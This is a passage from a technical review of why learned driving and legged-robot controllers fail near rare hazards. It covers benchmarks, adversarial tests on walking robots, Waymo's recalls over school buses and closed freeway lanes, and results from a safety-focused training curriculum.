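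These results fit the thin-data explanation, since the controllers had no examples of the right response. But for the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians, the standard route contained no hazard, so the comparison is between an ordinary road and a dangerous one. A controller might do worse on the dangerous road even with plenty of training.

Pairs of routes with a similar hazard give better evidence. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at standard roadworks, but zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large warning sign in the road. TransFuser++ scored 33 at the standard roadworks and zero without the main warning sign. Removing cones or a sign is unlikely to make the site harder to drive around, so a smaller margin probably doesn't explain either result. PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to respond to the cones, and TransFuser++ to the sign, rather than to the blocked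 lane.

Even on the standard routes, the four controllers averaged only about 62 out of 100 when they had to steer around an obstacle. They struggled with familiar obstacles too, so difficulty still matters in this category.

### How much difficulty alone explains

A planner that did not learn from data helps show roughly how hard a scenario is, because its failures cannot come from gaps in training data. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a planner in a test of motion planners, which decide the path a car will follow. The paper describes each scenario in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. For example, a cut-in requires another car to enter the lane between 1 and 15 metres ahead within a set time window.

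A language model drafts the scenario's conditions from a plain description. A solver then changes an existing scene as little as possible to satisfy them. It first works out the other car's dangerous move, assuming the car under test does not react. The car under test can respond no sooner than 0.6 seconds after the move becomes noticeable, and the scenario is valid only if some response avoids a crash.

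Zeng and colleagues tested two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 such scenarios from each of two scene collections, nuScenes and CommonRoad. They also ran both planners on the same scenes without the dangerous move. On CommonRoad, they used the reactive planner, which is not learned, as a reference. A run failed if the planner caused a collision or left the road.

| Scenes | Planner | Failures in original scenes | Failures with dangerous move | Increase in points (95% interval) |
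|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 (5 to 25) |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 1% | 8% | 7 (2 to 12) |

If the reactive planner's 7 points come from difficulty alone, difficulty explains about 70 per cent of Diffusion Planner's extra failures on CommonRoad and about half of Flow Planner's. The remaining 3 points for Diffusion Planner and 8 for Flow Planner could come from training. These shares are uncertain because the intervals overlap widely and the reactive planner ran in a different simulator. The reactive planner's hand-written rules also have weaknesses. Seven of its eight failures were collisions that braking would have avoided, so better rules could lower the 7 points.

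Zeng and colleagues also made the same kind of event harsher. In one version, the car ahead brakes to a stop, and the car under test would have to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop behind it at the safe distance that the scenario prescribes. Avoiding a collision takes less braking, typically about 2 metres per second squared in the nuScenes cases. On 82 CommonRoad cases, the harsher version raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 14 to 57 per cent and Diffusion Planner's from 9 to 28 per cent. It leaves less margin for a late or weak response, but such events are probably also rarer in ordinary driving data. Running the reactive planner on the harsher cases would help to separate the effect of the smaller margin from the effect of rarity.

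*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places people and vehicles controlled by language models in more than 230 driving scenarios, where rule-based planners also struggle. On the part of the benchmark that tests for collisions, the simple rule-based planner IDM had a safety score of 0.51 out of 1, and a stronger one, PDM Closed, scored 0.77. Diffusion Planner scored 0.43, although it made more progress along the route than any other planner. A planner that combines rules and learning had the best safety score, also 0.77. The scenes are evidently hard even for planners that don't rely on training data, but scores depend too much on the choice of rules for any single rule-based planner to be a reliable measure of difficulty.

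Another clue to a scene's difficulty is whether different planners fail in it. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, compared planned paths with an expert's in 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset to see whether each path added a threat that the expert had avoided. Among paths from the planner Poutine, 65 per cent did, as did 51 per cent of those from another planner, RAP. Many of these threats were minor, and collision threats appeared in only 17 and 9 per cent of paths, respectively.

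Of the scenes where at least one of the two planners had a problem, both had one in 73 per cent. If their problems were independent, this overlap would be only about 40 per cent, given their problem rates of 65 and 51 per cent. Some scenes are therefore harder for both planners. The cause could be a small margin, but two planners trained on similar recordings could also have the same gaps. On another benchmark, NAVSIM, the failures of five planners overlapped by only 17 to 44 per cent. Sun and colleagues attribute this lower overlap to NAVSIM's scoring method.

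### Attacks on walking robots

In robot locomotion, an attack can test how the controller handles a harmful sequence of small disturbances. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall. This attacking network loses reward for every moment the robot stays up and gains reward for making the robot's body tilt or shake or its motors exceed their limits. Reversing the robot's own reward did not work, because the attacking network then learned to make the robot walk badly without falling.

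The first target was a basic controller that received no information about the terrain. Four standard tests, which push the robot in random directions or at random times, caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials. The attacking network used pushes within the same limit of 100 newtons per axis and made the robot fall every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics succeeded when given five minutes each to attack the robot by joystick.

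Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, used in a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. They made it lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and on a real robot, by combining changing speed commands with false readings of the body's tilt and direction. The readings were wrong by at most 3 degrees, and errors almost that large also occurred when the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, so the danger came from a rare sequence of ordinary errors. Attacks limited to 2 degrees failed. In simulation, attacks that used only commands, only false readings or only pushes on the feet also failed, but every combination of two worked.

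On simulated stairs, the attacking network learned to turn the robot toward the edge of a step, where the robot had less margin for error, and then make it fall. On flat ground, the network attacked directly.

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues kept the controller's training objective but replaced random disturbances with learned attacks in 5 per cent of cases. Newly trained attackers could no longer make the robot fall, even with errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot followed its speed commands about as accurately as before, so it had not simply become slower or more cautious. The result suggests that a lack of examples had caused much of the weakness. Some of the improvement may have come from the additional training itself. Training a controller for equally long on random disturbances could test this.

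The protection did not extend to every attack. When Shi and colleagues trained the basic controller against sideways pushes from only one side, a new attacker succeeded and tended to push from the other side. One would expect this if the controller had learned from its examples without learning a general way to keep its balance.

### Failures on familiar terrain

Results from a humanoid robot support the margin explanation. In *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to copy human movements while adapting the robot's steps to the ground. In simulation, it completed every trial on flat ground and 94.0 per cent of 1,650 trials on slopes, boxes and stairs. The success rate depended strongly on both the movement and the terrain. The table shows the percentage of trials completed, with 30 trials for each entry.

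| Movement | Flat ground | Steepest slope (13.5°) | 20 cm box | Stairs, 10 cm steps | Stairs, 15 cm steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Running | 100 | 83 | 60 | 73 | 30 |
| Dancing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Backflip | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cartwheel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 43 |

The robot had trained on terrain that covered these heights and slopes. On the same stairs, it completed every walking trial but only 30 per cent of running trials. A natural explanation is that running leaves less time to place each foot and correct a bad landing.

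In a separate test, Wang and colleagues measured some of this margin directly. A backflip and other movements that depended on exact timing succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time only if the robot was within 0.1 metres and 0.1 seconds of the intended position and timing relative to the obstacle. Walking and similar movements tolerated every offset tested.

Sparse training data may still have contributed to the failures. Before training the final policy, Wang and colleagues removed the 7.4 per cent of examples that an earlier "teacher" policy could not follow. This removed about 5 per cent of the walking and running examples, possibly including many of the hardest runs up stairs. More data of all kinds also helped. The policy completed 78.9 per cent of terrain trials when trained on a quarter of the movement recordings, and 94.0 per cent when trained on all of them. In the full test, the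 robot fell in 2.4 per cent of trials and strayed too far from the intended movement in another 3.6 per cent.

### Why stress tests cannot settle the cause

Stress tests tend to find situations that are at once unfamiliar, difficult and close to a hazard, partly because of how the searches work. A search for the highest chance of failure favours states where the controller makes large errors and where errors do the most harm. So even if unfamiliarity and closeness to a hazard were unrelated across all driving, they would often occur together among the failures a search finds first.

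To separate the effects of unfamiliarity and little room for error, testers need situations with only one of them. The irrelevant objects in Fail2Drive were new but left the car plenty of room, and they did little harm. Wang and colleagues' stairs were within the range of the training terrain but left a running robot little room, and it usually failed. However, PlanT 2.0 failed at roadworks without cones, where there was no obvious loss of room, which suggests that unfamiliarity can also cause failure. These results come from different controllers and tasks, so they cannot show which cause is more common.

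Changing the training data would test the cause more directly, but Gerstenecker and colleagues forbid training on their new scenes so that the benchmark keeps testing unfamiliar situations. As a result, the benchmark cannot be used to find out whether a few examples of a blocked road would teach PlanT 2.0 to stop.

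## What deployed driverless cars show

Waymo's driverless taxis encounter blocked roads and closed lanes in real traffic. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The taxis crash much less often than human drivers, but they have also repeated a few mistakes in unusual situations, sometimes after a software update meant to correct them.

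### The average record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The count of 3 could be low by chance, but even 9, roughly the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, would be about 85 per cent fewer. The table gives crashes with any reported injury, for the most common crash types.

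| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so the second row includes those in which another driver ran into a Waymo car. A taxi passes close to pedestrians and cyclists all day, so if the software were generally poor near hazards, those rows would probably look much worse. It could still be poor near hazards it rarely encounters.

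The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. People do not report every crash, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and neither the Waymo data nor the human data include much snow. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the comparison, based on 56.7 million Waymo miles.

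The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where many of the incidents described below took place. The comparison also counts only crashes, so it excludes cases where a car breaks a safety rule without hitting anything.

### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for such buses. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

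Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led the software to treat its own car, while it waited for a school bus, as an obstacle to the bus and to drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It updated the software in every affected car in its fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, without garage visits, and then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

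The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. The software had correctly stopped the car, and the mistake was the worker's, but a system that recognized the signals reliably would not have needed the worker's answer.

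On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the software update. The Austin school district had documented 19 school bus violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented six more. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is not public, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

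Even a serious weakness of this kind hardly affects the crash record. If one in 100 such violations led to a serious injury, the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta would have added an average of 0.25 crashes to Waymo's 3, compared with the 58 expected from human drivers.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make the cars respond better to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again.

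In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo names two possible causes, which may have acted together. The software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be inside one.

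All 13 incidents happened on three days. Cars of the same generation run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. The 13 incidents may therefore represent only a few different closures. Human drivers have different habits, so they are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes at a confusing site.

Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company should have investigated thoroughly after the first construction-zone event, in April, instead of waiting for more. He counts construction zones as the third problem, after floods and school buses, where incidents continued despite a quick fix.

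*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (recall notice, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

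In another incident that week, a Waymo car tried to overtake a police "traffic break". InsideEVs' *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that police create such a break by driving slowly from side to side across all lanes with their lights on, which holds back traffic while debris or an accident is cleared from the road ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

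On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a permanent remedy.

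### Flooded roads and police hand signals

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads.

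The sensors had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have prevented this. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle but wrong for deep water, just as the right response changed on the gravel shoulder in the earlier steering example. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which limits their exposure to a hazard that the software cannot yet judge.

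The second recall of 19 November 2026 followed a collision and concerned intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver who sees a van pass in front of an officer still knows that the officer is there. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

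### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The number of incidents does not show how likely a car is to fail when it meets a closed lane or a school bus. For that, one also needs the number of encounters, or exposure. If $k$ is the number of failures and $N$ the number of encounters, the failure rate is

$$\hat q=\frac{k}{N}.$$

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November 2026. They failed at about 1 in 90 closures if they met 1,000 in that time, or about 1 in 9,000 if they met 100,000. Even if the number of closures were known, chance would leave the rate uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, or more if several cars failed at the same site. The missing number of closures therefore adds far more uncertainty than the small number of incidents.

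Judging the update by the school-bus incidents also requires accounting for how long and how far the cars drove before and after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. The fleet was also driving more. In October 2025, NHTSA reported that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and had driven just over 100 million miles in total as of July 2025. If that total counts the same kind of miles as the 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, the cars averaged about 3.4 million miles a week between those dates.

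The next table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter. In it, 15 incidents occur in the nine weeks before the update ended and 30 in 36 school weeks after, so two-thirds come after the update.

| Period | Encounters per week | Total encounters | Incidents | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the end of the update | 1,000 | 9,000 | 15 | 1 in 600 |
| Afterwards, if encounters rise with mileage | 1,700 | 61,200 | 30 | 1 in 2,040 |
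| Afterwards, if cars mostly avoid buses | 200 | 7,200 | 30 | 1 in 240 |

In the second row, the update cuts the failure rate by about 70 per cent, although most of the incidents came after it. In the third row, the rate more than doubles. The third row is plausible because Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so or planned to. If Waymo had agreed, violations would probably have fallen even if the software had not improved.

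Similarly, if Waymo's update of 6 November reduced its cars' exposure to closed lanes, as stated in the notice, fewer entries into closed lanes would not show that the cars handled the remaining closures any better.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on how buses are monitored. The bus in the January case had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras would probably report fewer violations for the same driving. NHTSA asked Waymo to include any allegation it knew of that a car had passed a bus that was preparing to load, loading or just finishing, or that had its stop arm out. A useful failure rate would have to count all encounters with buses in these situations, including the many in which the car waited properly and nobody had a reason to file a report.

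A comparison with human drivers would also require data on their encounters with buses. In January, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car, but we can't infer from this how many drivers stop for buses on other days. Waymo's Safety Board looked at rates of illegal passing by human drivers before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the recall filing does not give those rates.

### How far the cases fit the claim

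These cases involve uncommon situations near a hazard or a legal limit, in a fleet that does well on average. They roughly fit the claim that controllers fail near hazards they rarely meet, but the fit is weaker when the claim's three links are examined separately.

In nearly every case, the right action was to stop, wait or stay out, but the car kept going. This matches the first link, that reward draws a policy toward the limit, because a taxi has to make progress. The learned controllers in Fail2Drive also did badly when they had to wait at a blocked road. In its explanations, Waymo mentions poorly balanced priorities, such as giving more weight to keeping out of a bus's way than to staying stopped, but it does not state in its filings whether engineers wrote those priorities by hand or the software learned them from a reward. Regulators also hear more about cars that go when they should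 wait than about cars that wait unnecessarily, so the same pattern could appear in their files even if Waymo's cars made both mistakes equally often.

Evidence for the second link, thin data, is indirect. Waymo searched its driving logs and found how rare difficult scenes are per mile, but its fleet drives many miles. At two million miles a week, a situation that comes up once in 100,000 miles occurs about 1,000 times a year. Waymo could therefore have many recordings of closed lanes. Outsiders do not know how many of them it uses in training, or whether 1,000 would be enough to cover all the ways road crews set out cones.

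The original school-bus fault is hard to explain by scarce training data alone. According to Waymo, the fault appeared only with the August 2025 release, although the feature for priority vehicles was older. Buses had not become rarer and, if anything, the cars met more of them once the school year began. The changed prediction method may have learned from unsuitable data, but Waymo does not say whether it was learned at all. Waymo then updated the software not to prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped, which looks more like resolving conflicting priorities than adding missing examples. The January incident had a different cause, the remote worker's wrong answer.

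The rival explanation, that these hazards leave little margin for error, only partly fits the incidents. A car stopped at a school bus has enough time to decide, and a slight steering or braking error won't carry it past the bus. Most of the incidents also ended without a collision, so some physical room was left. The legal margin is much smaller, because a single wrong decision to move is a violation, even though the same decision would usually do no harm on an open street. Physical margin may have mattered more on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA recorded one injury and opened an investigation, which does not in itself establish a cause.

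All of these cases come from one company, Waymo, whose system also relies on maps, weather-related controls and remote staff. An error in any of these can put a car in a closed lane, even if the learned parts of the software work as intended. Waymo could retrain the same software with more examples of closed lanes to find out how much sparse training data contributed to these cases, but outsiders cannot do this without the software and its training data.

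## Training trials on legged robots that change only the curriculum

Retraining is much easier to study on legged robots than on driverless taxis. Training a walking policy in simulation takes minutes or hours, so researchers can repeat it many times, changing the curriculum to vary the training data while keeping the reward, the robot and the learning method the same.

### Thousands of simulated robots on graded terrain

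Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe what has become the standard method. A single policy controls 4,096 copies of a robot in simulation. After every half second of simulated time, PPO updates the policy using the steps just recorded from all the copies. The 1,500 training updates take under 20 minutes on one graphics processor and give the policy about 34 days of simulated walking.

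The robots walk on square patches of slopes, rough ground, obstacles and stairs, sorted into levels of difficulty. The lowest stairs have 5-centimetre steps and the highest 20-centimetre ones. Three rules move the robots between levels:

- A robot that walks off the edge of its patch goes up a level.
- A robot that covers less than half the commanded distance goes down a level.
- A robot that completes the top level goes to a random level, so that the policy does not forget easier ground.

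The method is still in use. *TactileStep* (2026) trains a humanoid on a grid with ten levels and promotes it according to how well it follows the commanded speed.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. A version of the standard curriculum was among the best methods in 13 of 20 tests, more often than any other. Training on terrain drawn evenly from the full range was never among the best, even in tests on that same kind of terrain. Go1 robots trained this way succeeded on only 34.9 per cent of mild random terrains. Those trained only on very easy terrain succeeded on 61.6 per cent, about the same as the 62.3 per cent for the standard curriculum. The standard curriculum did better than very easy terrain alone on stairs, trenches and other structured terrain that no method had trained on,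 with 45.8 per cent success against 38.6 per cent.

A policy that falls over at once evidently learns little from examples on difficult ground. Li, Li and Hutter (2026) saw the same in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* when they gave the most practice to the running speeds with the lowest reward. The robot kept failing at those speeds and learned little. A fair test of the thin-data explanation therefore has to add near-hazard examples that the policy is already good enough to learn from.

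### Why promotion by success can miss rare failures

The standard curriculum rules are based on distance, so a robot can advance even while hitting its shins on every stair. Rudin and colleagues' reward penalizes these contacts, but a run ends only if the robot's body touches something. Once the robots have mastered the top level, they are spread evenly over all levels, so they practice no more on a staircase that causes trouble in one run in 100 than on one that never does.

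*Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) counts successes directly, promoting a robot after three in a row and demoting it after five failures in a row. A robot that fails one climb in 20 has an 86 per cent chance of succeeding in its first three climbs, but only about 3 chances in 10 million of failing in its first five. These rules move robots to suitable terrain quickly, but a 5 per cent failure rate has little effect on them.

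*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes an older method that favours terrain on which the robot makes good progress between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. Policies trained this way crossed test terrain more often than those trained on terrain sampled uniformly. But terrain that the robot handles 99 per cent of the time counts as too easy under this method. The resulting controller completed four one-hour missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge without a failure. This is weak evidence about rare failures, as the attacks on another controller from that competition showed.

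Li and colleagues' own method follows learning progress, the change in a task's average reward $R$ from one stage of training to the next:

$$\text{LP}_j=R_j-R_{j-1},\qquad \text{probability of choosing the task}\ \propto\ e^{\text{LP}_j/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ concentrates practice on the fastest-improving tasks. This avoids hopeless tasks without anyone having to rank them by difficulty. But suppose a good run earns 100 points and a fall halves the score. A robot that falls in one run in 100 and then stops falling improves its average by only half a point, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

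Other curricula aim mainly at speed. *TransCurriculum* (Mishra, Raj and colleagues, 2026) divides commands, terrain and physical conditions such as friction into 4,000 combinations, then extends practice from those where the robot already does well to neighbouring ones. A real Go1 robot reached 4.1 metres per second on carpet but completed only half of its short runs over rocks.

### How Predictive Safety Curricula work

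Ovinnikov and colleagues at ANYbotics designed Predictive Safety Curricula (PSC) to find conditions in which a robot usually succeeds but sometimes does something dangerous. The standard curriculum runs first. Once the robots reach its highest level, PSC begins to redirect their practice:

1. Record the safety cost at every step.
2. Train a safety critic to predict the future cost from each state.
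3. Give each completed run a risk score based on the critic's predictions.
4. Choose terrain and commands with high scores more often.
5. Replay random events, such as pushes, from runs with high scores.

The safety cost is the same as for the staircase robot. Each thigh or shank in contact adds one point, while tilting and folding the legs add amounts that grow with the size of the violation. The critic predicts the discounted total of future cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a contact 1.4 seconds ahead counts half as much as one now.

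The critic predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost rather than a single number. Each quantile is a level that the cost will stay below with a given probability. These probabilities are evenly spaced, and the highest two are about 95 and 98 per cent. The critic's training target for each state is the cost of the next step plus 0.99 times its own predictions for the state that follows, so the cost of a collision also affects the predictions for the moments before it.

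The risk of a state is the average of its two largest quantiles, an estimate of upper-tail risk. Suppose one state has 32 quantiles of 0.5, and a second state has 30 quantiles of 0 and two of 8. Both states have a mean predicted cost of 0.5, but the upper-tail risk is 0.5 in the first and 8 in the second. PSC averages this risk over all states in a run, then over up to 128 recent runs with the same terrain type, level and range of commands.

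For each terrain type, the priority of a combination of level and commands is

$$P=0.7\,S+0.2\,A+0.1\,U,$$

where $S$ is the risk score, $A$ grows with the time since the robots last practised that level, and $U$ is larger for levels with few recorded runs. PSC rescales all three to run from 0 to 1. It then makes 30 per cent of its choices evenly and the rest in proportion to $P$. If one of ten combinations had a priority of 1 and the others 0.2, the riskiest would get 28 per cent of the practice instead of 10.

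PSC gives each random event the score of the whole run in which it occurred. It stores up to 64 examples of each kind of event and replays a stored one 40 per cent of the time, favouring those with high scores. This scoring assigns blame only roughly, because a harmless push can get a high score if the floor in that run happened to be slippery.

These trials change the curriculum but keep the reward and PPO's loss the same, so any difference between the trained policies must come from the data they learned from. ANYbotics discards the critic after training, but some fast-walking robots use one during operation to trigger a recovery controller.

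### Results in simulation

Ovinnikov and colleagues trained six policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D with each curriculum. The closest competitor was a curriculum based on learning progress, following Li and colleagues. It used the same replay mechanism for random events but a different score to choose what to practise. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed because the robot's torso touched something.

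| Test terrain | Sensor noise | Learning progress | PSC | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels equally | Normal | 5.60 | 5.44 | 0.16 |
| More of the hard levels | Normal | 6.19 | 4.81 | 1.38 |
| Mostly hard levels | Normal | 7.19 | 6.69 | 0.50 |
| All levels equally | Doubled | 7.73 | 7.18 | 0.55 |
| More of the hard levels | Doubled | 8.80 | 7.47 | 1.33 |
| Mostly hard levels | Doubled | 10.92 | 10.08 | 0.84 |

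PSC did better in all six tests, but even the largest difference, 1.38 points, is only about 1.7 times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. The tests also used the same policies, so they don't confirm the result separately.

The two curricula chose similar terrain. Late in training, their average distributions of practice across combinations of terrain and level overlapped by about 97 per cent. Either a small shift in terrain was enough to matter, or the choice of random events accounted for much of the difference.

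The 10 per cent of states that the critic rated riskiest were 6.9 times as likely as the average state to lead to a torso collision within two seconds. But directing practice toward danger did not always reduce failures. Averaged over the six tests, 6.9 per cent of runs failed under PSC and 7.7 per cent under learning progress, which takes no direct account of safety cost. Four variants of PSC that also directed practice toward danger did worse than both. Failures rose to 9.6 per cent when Ovinnikov and colleagues replaced the upper-tail score with the mean of all 32 quantiles, and to 8.6 per cent when they used the worst costs from recent runs instead of the critic's predictions. Averaging over the worst 10 or 20 per cent of outcomes instead of the worst 5 gave failure rates of 8.2 and 8.7 per cent.

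The results also varied too much between training runs to establish that the upper-tail score caused the difference. It beat the mean in five of six pairs of runs, by an average of 2.7 points with a standard deviation of 3.0.

In a second simulated trial, Ovinnikov and colleagues used the software that ANYbotics trains its stair-climbing robot, ANYmal-X, with. They trained three policies per curriculum and tested them on stairs at six settings, each faster and harder than the last. Almost no runs failed at the easiest setting. The table shows the results for the other five.

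| Setting | Failures with learning progress | Failures with PSC | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.15% | 55% |
| 3 | 3.94% | 2.65% | 33% |
| 4 | 9.46% | 8.10% | 14% |
| 5 | 23.86% | 20.84% | 13% |
| 6 (hardest) | 40.12% | 37.54% | 6% |

PSC reduced the failure rate by more percentage points at the harder settings, but it removed a smaller share of the failures there. This would be expected if sparse training data caused many of the failures on moderate stairs, while a small margin for error caused most of those on the hardest stairs at the highest speeds. With three policies per curriculum, the pattern is only suggestive. Training may also have covered the hardest settings less.

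### Results on real robots

The tests on real robots produced larger differences. In one, ANYmal-D walked over a single step 25 centimetres high and 40 centimetres deep at a commanded speed of 0.7 metres per second. Ovinnikov and colleagues tested three policies per curriculum for 100 crossings each and counted contacts from recordings. The table gives averages per 100 crossings.

| | Standard curriculum | Learning progress | PSC |
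|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings with a shank collision | 25.7 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| Foot scuffs | 31.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 |

PSC reduced crossings with a shank collision by 63 per cent compared with learning progress, and it had the fewest in all three sets of matched training runs. But foot scuffs doubled, to about the rate under the standard curriculum, where the rate varied greatly between policies. The safety cost leaves out the foot, so it did not steer PSC towards situations in which the foot scrapes the step.

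In the other test, a robot climbed and descended a staircase 50 times with each of two policies. Its shanks hit the stairs in 33 of the 50 trials under the standard curriculum and in none under PSC. Foot scuffs fell from 14 to 7. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference in shank collisions between these two policies, although the PSC policy's true collision rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The test did not include a policy trained with learning progress, and another pair of training runs might have produced a smaller gap.

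These results are good evidence that a lack of suitable practice caused many of the shank collisions. The reward already penalized these collisions, and the robot was physically able to avoid them. On the staircase, it walked at nearly the same speed with both policies, so it did not become safer by slowing down.

New data can still widen the margin even if the reward stays the same. For example, a robot that cannot measure how slippery a floor is must use much the same gait on dry and slippery floors. If slippery floors become more common in training, a more careful gait earns the highest average reward. With PSC, the robot may similarly have learned to lift its shanks higher rather than to correct its steps more accurately. Measuring how far the legs clear each step would help show which it learned. The extra foot scuffs on the single step are some evidence against a generally higher gait.

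### Terrain built from observed failures

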